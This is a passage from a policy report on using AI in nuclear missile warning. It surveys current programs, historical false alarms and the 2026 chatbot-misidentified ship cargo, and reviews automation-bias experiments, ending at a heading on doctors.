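The rule-based software that raises launch alerts is already in service. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Those data were previously held in separate systems, so nobody could see them all together. The paper also describes image-recognition software that monitors mobile launchers and language software that scans diplomatic messages and intelligence reports. It names no nuclear system that uses either, so these two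 descriptions are better evidence of what is possible than of what is in use.

The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes its warning data with FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). According to Sodders, FORGE processes all the data centrally, whereas earlier systems often kept it separate, and in future it will match infrared detections with tracks from ground radars. Space Systems Command has announced a second round of operational acceptance, which gave operators at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado new infrared processing. By early 2027, FORGE is planned to support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock missile watch.

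Sodders doesn't describe FORGE as AI, but it belongs near the top of any inventory of software that judges before a person does. When one program handles both infrared and radar data, a fault in it may affect both, even though the sensors work on different physical principles.

The satellites are changing at the same time. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which dated back to 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A much larger constellation is being built in low orbit. According to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver?*, launches of satellites with some operational capability began in September 2025. GAO expects the constellation to cost $35 billion through fiscal 2029 and warns that technical and supply problems could delay it.

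Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction, built for the Space-Based Infrared System, is the best documented use of machine learning among programs in development. A false track is a path that software draws for a missile that doesn't exist. Nearly all false tracks end on an operator's screen and never become false warnings of attack. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, and C4ISRNET reports that Space Force personnel follow thousands of potential missile incidents every month.

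The program learned from archived tracks, both real and false. It compares characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude with known profiles and marks tracks that don't look like missiles. Reim reports an 80 percent cut in false tracks, while Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* promises 70 percent. If the figure of 1,200 false tracks for each real launch is right, 240 or 360 would remain. The operator would have far fewer tracks to look at, but almost all of them would still be false.

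Neither percentage covers the more dangerous error, which is marking a real missile as false. A filter that rejected everything would remove 100 percent of false tracks. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge of the program, told C4ISRNET that it must not missort any real missile, but that is an aim, not a measured rate. An oversight body should ask for the share of false tracks removed, the share of real missiles rejected, and the number of real launches in the test. Even if a filter passes all 100 real launches in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

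It is also unclear what the program does with a track it rates as probably not a missile. In Stengel's account, it labels the track and still shows it to the operator. But if operators still check every such track, it is hard to see what has fallen by 70 or 80 percent. Perhaps the program moves these tracks to a separate list that operators check less carefully. The published descriptions fit either design, though operators would keep the decision with a label and lose most of it with a hidden list. Northrop planned to deliver the program in early 2025, but neither the company nor the Space Force seems to have confirmed publicly that it is in use.

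STRATCOM is also developing AI-based tools that General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called "human-led decision support tools." Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers expect AI to play a key role in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense. The DIU engine was still at the request-for-proposals stage in September 2026.

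Hays found no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. The Pentagon is concentrating on planning, operations, office work and intelligence analysis, and has already used AI to support intelligence analysis in its operations in Iran.

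That is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan warns that AI used in intelligence work can influence nuclear decisions indirectly. An inventory that covers only systems with "nuclear" in their name would leave out such AI.

### What AI could add to warning

US commanders' first argument for AI is the volume of data. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command says that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of nuclear command systems because there will be too much data to process any other way. Cotton spoke of terabytes that "would otherwise hit the floor". Stengel explained that a more sensitive sensor also picks up more false tracks, so better sensors alone don't solve this problem.

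AI might also separate real launches from harmless events more accurately. Hays says it could learn to rule out space debris and reflected sunlight, and Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches. Agahi adds that AI could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings to detect when a warning comes from a broken instrument. This is one of the more attractive ideas, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Commanders also hope AI will save time, though that helps only if the people at the end of the chain get the extra time.

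Some supporters want AI to help with the decision itself. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that it could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but insists that no responsible government can hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rautenbach (2022) writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce the effect of human error and bias in a crisis, but that its unaddressed limits could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

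Opponents of AI tend to overlook that keeping it out of a function leaves the work to older software, not to a person reading the raw data. This strengthens the commanders' argument, because the older software also drops signals and may be worse at choosing which ones. With 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, operators without a better filter must either skim or raise the threshold, and they may miss something either way. The relevant comparison is between the new filter and the old one on the same recorded data.

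### Why some functions should stay closed to it

The arguments against AI apply to some of the eight steps much more than to others. Scarce data, for example, is a serious problem for software that judges whether an attack is under way, because no recording of a large nuclear attack exists. It matters much less for a filter that separates glints from rockets, because the Space Force has an archive of both and adds to it every month. Lin argues more generally that people can recognize a bad output only if they can test it against *ground truth*, an independent record of what really happened. Analysts can usually establish later whether a rocket left the ground, but they might not learn whether an attack assessment was right until the warheads arrive.

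Brittleness, the tendency of a model to fail on inputs unlike its training data, gets worse toward the later steps. Stengel acknowledges that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. Until they do, a filter based on the speed, shape and altitude of known missiles may classify a new one as a false track. The software thus has the least data on an adversary's newest weapon, which may also matter most in a surprise attack.

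Deception makes this worse. Someone who learns what the filter treats as noise can try to make a missile look like noise, or make something harmless look like a missile. Mishra and Reiner say that reliably resisting such manipulation remains a difficult technical problem. Written rules can be deceived too, since an adversary who obtains one can read exactly where its limits lie. But engineers can find those limits first, which is harder with a learned model.

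Lin's most developed objection is opacity. Nobody can read a learned model's rules, and the model by itself finds correlations, not causes. It can show that a track resembles thousands of earlier launches, but not that the object is hot because an engine is burning. That may be enough for sorting routine tracks, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a country is under attack, when the officer needs to know whether something else could have produced the same pattern.

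Lin's example is a US false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A person who saw only that computer's output might have made the same mistake. The example is therefore less an argument against AI than against relying on any judge, human or machine, whose information all comes through one channel.

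General Neuman's defense of human control has the same weakness. Neuman said a human must be in the loop because, if the data are corrupted, there is no way to tell whether the output is right. But a person who sees only the output can't tell either, so the human check works only if that person has another source to compare it with.

Lin lists six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky: mistakes have small consequences, a similar commercial application exists, people have time to review the output, there is a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage if the AI fails. Lin doesn't combine them into a score, but the more conditions a use meets, the better the case for it. Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will fail, meets nearly all of them, while a machine's judgment that an attack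 is real meets almost none.

Hays sorts uses by risk in a similar way. Monitoring the health of sensors is low risk, automatic sorting of information in command centers is medium risk, and threat assessment by opaque models is high risk. But sensor monitoring stays low risk only if the program flags suspect sensors and leaves them connected. Suppose satellites report a launch and a radar that should detect the missile detects nothing. If a monitoring program classifies the radar as faulty and disconnects it, the program removes the only evidence against the alarm.

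The table applies the same condition to the other main functions in warning. If software deletes data instead of labeling it, the next person loses the chance to disagree. The defaults in the last column are judgments based on the arguments above, not any government's policy.

| Function | Main reason to admit AI | Main reason for caution | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting faulty sensors | A malfunction can look like an attack | It may dismiss a healthy sensor that disagrees with the others | Admit it to flag a sensor, not to disconnect it |
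| Sorting out false tracks | Heavy workload, good records to learn from | It may hide an unfamiliar missile | Admit it to label tracks, and keep every track viewable |
| Linking readings across sensors | Too many readings to join by hand | One wrong link distorts every later step | Admit it if the display shows other plausible links |
| Classifying and attributing | Fast comparison with known signatures | New weapons, deception, guesses about ownership | Admit it as advice, with "unknown" as a possible answer |
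| Summarizing intelligence | More reports than analysts can read | Missing caveats, and no radar to check it against | Admit it only with sources attached and the use of AI disclosed |
| Judging whether an attack is real | Speed | No real examples, and no ground truth in time | Keep it out |

The case for keeping AI out of the function in the last row is stronger than for any other in the table, at least until someone finds a way to test a model without relying on the assumptions behind its training data. Simulated attacks would come from those same assumptions, so a good result would mainly show that the model had learned them. Defenders of AI could still argue that a model more accurate than officers in thousands of simulations might deserve at least an advisory role, and better models will make that argument harder to dismiss.

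Keeping AI out of one function may achieve little if AI performs all the functions that feed into it. Lin notes that in a fully automated chain, the national leader would have only the information the software provides. An officer who makes the attack assessment from a fully fused display is in nearly the same position. That officer needs at least one source that hasn't passed through the fusion software, such as a telephone line to a radar site crew watching their own screen.

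## What let people reject past false alarms

When false warnings of a Soviet attack appeared on American screens in 1979 and 1980, officers rejected them within minutes, largely because some sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty computer. Software that combines everything into one assessment could prevent officers from seeing such data separately. For past false alarms, it therefore matters what people looked at before rejecting the warning, and whether they could still have looked at it if they had received only a finished assessment.

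### How often the American system warned

After the 1980 alarms, US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to look at unusual data. A threat assessment conference brings in senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and begins steps to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference brings in the President.

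| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. They dealt with something a sensor had really picked up or with changes to the sensors, so officers had constant practice at finding harmless explanations. False data from faulty equipment was much rarer. NORAD thought it happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980.

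GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a real object in flight. In one, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the President's national security adviser, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he describes how "chilling" it was to hear NORAD repeat, with four or five minutes left, that it had high confidence in the system. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in the Secretary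 of Defense, as the rules technically required. But no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time passed. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but it too belonged to a falling space object. In these cases, someone who heard only the confidence level could tell that the equipment was working but not whether the country was under attack.

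In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

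The order in which sensors report can also expose an error. In June 1978, a computer mistake at one radar set off a seven-minute conference. That radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have reported a real attack first. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, therefore considered an attack very unlikely from the start.

### November 1979: test data on a live display

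On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its data somehow reached the regular warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls the usual story, that a training tape was loaded by mistake, a distortion. Investigators worked on the problem for four months but could not reproduce the exact failure. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

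Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a secret memorandum (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). According to Brown, the NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. But the Pentagon center and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. In less than sixty seconds, officers there noticed things that a real attack could not have produced.

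NORAD found similar mismatches after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had reported no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 approaching.

Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure different intervals.

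Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on alert. Brown wrote that they took no extra alert measures, while Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The New York Times reported a "low level alert" at missile bases, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Brown had a reason to defend the system, but his account is probably the best evidence of the three because it comes from a secret report to the President within two weeks of the event.

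### June 1980: a fault after the analysis

In 1980 NORAD's computers analyzed the sensor data correctly. The error occurred afterwards, in a separate device that put the results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

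The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the same screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches. The data for NORAD's own screen took another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. SAC still ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, in less than two minutes. SAC did this even when it knew a warning was ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real.

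Six minutes after the first false number, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already. People in the Pentagon would presumably have noticed if that many missiles had landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different warnings. The first clue was easy to see because the same boards displayed both the computer's output and what the sensors had detected.

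Alert measures continued after people had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference also made Pacific Command prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

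On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers came back. NORAD had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it failed. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

Several repairs made errors easier for people to see. NORAD got a display of what it was sending to others, and line tests no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's message, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The command centers also kept voice lines open all the time.

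As one temporary repair, NORAD switched to a backup computer that gave all the command centers the same information. This bypassed the faulty device but removed one of the clues from 3 June, because the screens would now match even when they were wrong.

An open voice line had already proved useful in March, when test data twice entered the system as if they were real. In one test, a computer at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) credits two precautions for the quick recognition of the switch error: all participants had known about the test for 72 hours, and they were connected by voice.

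People further from the sensors found it harder to reject false alarms. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, describes one case in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he planned to phone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

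The Archive dates the calls to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the calls. The story is second-hand and may have been embellished in retelling. But if it is roughly right, Brzezinski had only a number to go on, and the second call, from the same source, raised it without adding independent evidence.

### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a land-based missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center near Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm.

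Most of what the public knows about this decision comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He recalled thinking that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellites' optical images could not see a rocket. Ground radars also detected nothing, but missiles from the United States would have come into their view only later, so this proved little at first. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces prepared to launch.

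Petrov's guess about American plans was reasonable but not safe to rely on. A war could start with a small strike on command centers, and an officer who reasoned the same way might dismiss it as a false alarm.

People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single system's data, because the procedures required confirmation from other systems, such as ground radars. If so, the radars would probably have ended the alarm whatever Petrov reported. Still, Soviet leaders were not inclined to discount a warning. Yuri Andropov, who led the country by the time of the alarm, had earlier headed the KGB. In a speech he gave in that role, which the National Security Archive (2018) published, he described the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 as not missing an enemy's preparations for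 nuclear attack.

In Petrov's version, he stopped the alarm because of what he knew about the system, while in Russia's official version a second type of sensor would have stopped it. Both checks depend on something other than the satellite computer's output.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it correctly, but its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The Russians thought a US attack might be starting, and President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Some specialists doubt that the alarm was as serious as Yeltsin made it sound.

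Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was moving away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice, which would have explained what the radar crew was tracking, had not reached them.

### Spring 2026: the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account in detail.

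An analyst at US Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the report.

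Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials decided to examine the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The military then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but this is the source's judgment and is hard to test.

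This is the only one of these cases in which modern AI combined the data, and it nearly caused a military operation. It was not a missile warning, though, and nobody was considering a nuclear launch.

The report's format hid its origin because readers treat the format as a sign of how someone produced the report. Until recently, an analyst had to do at least some of the work to fill in such a document, and would normally have read the sources, chosen what to include and written the conclusion. With AI, an analyst can skip that work and produce a document that looks the same to a commander. Officials seem to have learned of the AI only when they looked into the report, so it presumably did not mention the chatbot prominently, if at all.

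Combining the sources made this worse. A reader who sees that a conclusion draws on both open and classified material may think the two sources confirm each other. Here a single program had interpreted both, so any agreement between them could have been the program's mistake. If the report had quoted the relevant line of the manifest, a reader could have asked a specialist what the listed material was. Disclosing analysts' use of generative AI, as Shanahan proposes, would have given readers a reason to be careful but would not have shown them which statement to check.

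A useful record of sources would also give the date of each source, because old information can mislead as badly as wrong information. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and its sources did not make clear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The published accounts don't give the ship's destination or the time between the report and the second look, and they don't mention any review of the report before it circulated. They also don't explain why officials looked again. If a rule required it, a procedure worked, though late, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the next report like this might get through.

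### Which checks would survive fusion

Suppose that in each of these cases the responsible person had received only one line, such as "attack under way, high confidence".

Brown's memo only partly supports Lin's view that an AI would have been fooled in November 1979, because the test data appeared on NORAD's processed display while the satellites and radars showed no attack. Fusion software would have received convincing signs of an attack if it took its data from NORAD's computer, but none if it was connected directly to the sensors. The officer reading its output could not have told which source it used. The inventory of machine judgments should therefore record the exact point at which each program takes in its data.

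Better fusion would not have prevented the June 1980 alarms, because the error came in after the analysis. The erratic count, which went from 2 to 200 to 2,020, exposed the error. A program that smooths its estimates, or writes them up as a summary, could have turned those jumps into a plausible "large attack". Calling NORAD would still have revealed the error, but only because its staff had a screen with a separate feed.

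Petrov in effect already had a fused verdict with the highest reliability rating. He could disagree with it because the system also reported how many missiles it had detected and operators had images to look at. If he had seen only the verdict, his only reason to doubt it would have been a general distrust of the system.

The Norwegian rocket incident supports the case for fusion. If software had matched the radar track to Norway's notice, the crew would have had an explanation almost at once. In October 1979, an automatic comparison with the catalog of objects in orbit might have identified the falling rocket body. In both cases, software could have given people a fact they lacked, but it is dangerous when it replaces facts they would otherwise have seen.

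In the case of the Chinese ship, commanders received only a combined assessment. Officials could still expose the error because they had time to go back to the analyst's work. There might not be time for that with a missile in flight.

The officers who rejected the false alarms compared a processed warning with a few simple facts, such as "this satellite has detected no launch". They did not work through raw data, so their example does not imply that officers should go back to it. In another 1980 memo to Carter, the Department of Defense argued that short missile flight times made a semi-automated system necessary to combine the readings of many sensors. A fused display could show the same simple facts in a corner of the screen, as long as they came by a separate route.

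### How far the lesson holds

None of these false alarms led to a nuclear war. If one had, there might be no report on it to study. The cases therefore show which checks worked, but not how often such checks fail.

Luck also played a part. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that a false alert could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Soviet training launch that caused a threat assessment conference came less than twelve weeks before the chip failure of 3 June 1980. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real launches, and officers could not have dismissed the false numbers on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing.

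Low tension between the superpowers also made people skeptical of the November 1979 alarm from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Officials drew very different conclusions from the same events. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. In a 1980 memo that TIME quotes, Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. About four years after its 1981 report, GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown's claim is too strong, because a handful of good outcomes can't establish that there is no chance of a bad one. Precautions can themselves be dangerous if the other side sees bombers start their engines. In November 1979 the Soviet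 leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

No attack was under way in any of these cases, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have a perfect record. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, raised a similar worry in 1979, writing that false alerts were not rare and that there was a disturbing "complacency" about handling them. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Past alarms do not show whether they could have. Experiments on automation bias give people both correct and incorrect advice, so they are better evidence of whether people can tell the difference.

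People cause false alarms too. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The US military had detected no missile and told the agency so within minutes, but 38 minutes passed before phones received a correction. Software that blocked any alert without a matching military warning would have prevented the false alarm. So the case for human judgment can't rest on people being more reliable than machines. In Hawaii, as at NORAD, people could identify the error because they had evidence from a source other than the person or machine that made it.

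### The checks that worked

The table lists the checks that exposed or helped expose these errors, and how a fused system could disable each one. Without Petrov's 1983 case, the list would lose only the check that relies on knowing a system's weaknesses.

| Check | Where it helped | How fusion could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| See what individual sensors have detected, by a route that avoids the suspect computer | November 1979, June 1980 | Every reading on the screen comes through the same program |
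| Look for confirmation from a second sensor | October 1979, September 1983 | The software treats one strong reading as enough, or dismisses a silent sensor as faulty |
| Ask people at another center what they see | March and June 1980 | All centers receive the same feed |
| Ask whether the number, order and timing of the reports fit an attack | June 1978, June 1980, September 1983 | The software smooths the count or leaves out the sequence |
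| Compare the warning with known tests, announced launches and objects in orbit | March 1980; would have helped in January 1995 | The software lacks this information, and officers no longer look for it themselves |
| Keep tracking until the path or the predicted impact settles the question | October 1979, March 1980, January 1995 | The first label stays on the screen after the track has changed |
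| Know how the system tends to fail | September 1983 | Frequent retraining makes operators' experience out of date |
| Trace a conclusion back to its source | Spring 2026 | The report gives the conclusion without the original evidence or any mention of AI |

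## How often people catch a machine's mistake

Evidence against a false warning helps only if someone looks at it and believes it over the machine. In experiments, people follow a machine's wrong output from less than a tenth of the time to well over half the time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag despite other evidence of it.

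Researchers call it a *commission error* when people act on a wrong alert or instruction, such as when an officer relays a false alarm even though the radar shows nothing. An *omission error* occurs when people overlook something because the machine didn't point it out, such as when an officer misses a real launch because the software has moved it to a list of probable false tracks. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is right, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

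### The first experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

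The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 percent of the unannounced events (2.44 of six), compared with 3 percent (0.18 of six) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 65 percent of the wrong instructions (3.92 of six), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at another part of the screen would have exposed the mistake.

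These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Asking operators whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about whether they will check it. The students' sense of responsibility was a better guide. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

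In Skitka's figures, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (89) than students without it (84). An oversight body that looked only at average accuracy would approve such an aid, even though it made people much worse at noticing what it missed. According to a presentation in NASA's online academy, the general rule is that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the worse the problems are when it fails.

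Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here. A warning officer who has to check an alert while running a telephone conference is in a similar position.

### Aircraft, simulated strikes and a nuclear crisis

In the main security experiments, people decide first, then see advice and can change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as its wings and tail. An adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants learned whether the adviser was an AI or a human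 analyst, and whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Some of them changed a wrong answer to a right one, so this is not an error rate. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. If the pattern is causal, a short introductory course could make wary staff overconfident.

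People followed an extensively tested human analyst even more readily than an extensively tested AI. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

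In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates are better measures of how often people miss a mistake than the paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which appear to include the rounds in which the advice was right, about half of the total. Even the model's estimates may be too low, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch.

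Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but not for every other difference between the cadets and the civilians, who were surveyed three years earlier.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the testing had taken place, but in the experiment the label had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Officers might trust an unchecked confidence score in the same way.

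People did much worse in two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 participants in a laboratory and the other with 423 online (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*). Participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for about two thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

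When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it was worse than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its humanlike appearance mattered little, because people still reversed their answer 65 percent of the time when a machine only displayed its view in a text box.

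Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An officer who agrees with the software might report more confidence to superiors than the evidence supports.

Many more people gave in to the robot than to the AI in the aircraft task, probably because they had less evidence to check it against. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture showed enough to settle the question, but in the drone task the deciding mark had vanished and people had only their memory. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions, so people need both the evidence and enough attention to use it.

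The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis summarized in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. The 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had 105 seconds to look at 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the assessment gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

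Of the people who had seen the AI perform well in the first four crises, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those who received no AI advice. These percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people and 3 of 34, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and no group received the same bad advice from a human. The experiment is better evidence that such an effect exists than of its size.

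Researchers have begun to involve people with more relevant experience. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop where participants, including military advisers, received uncertain and AI-assisted information in a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis.

### Doctors given wrong advice

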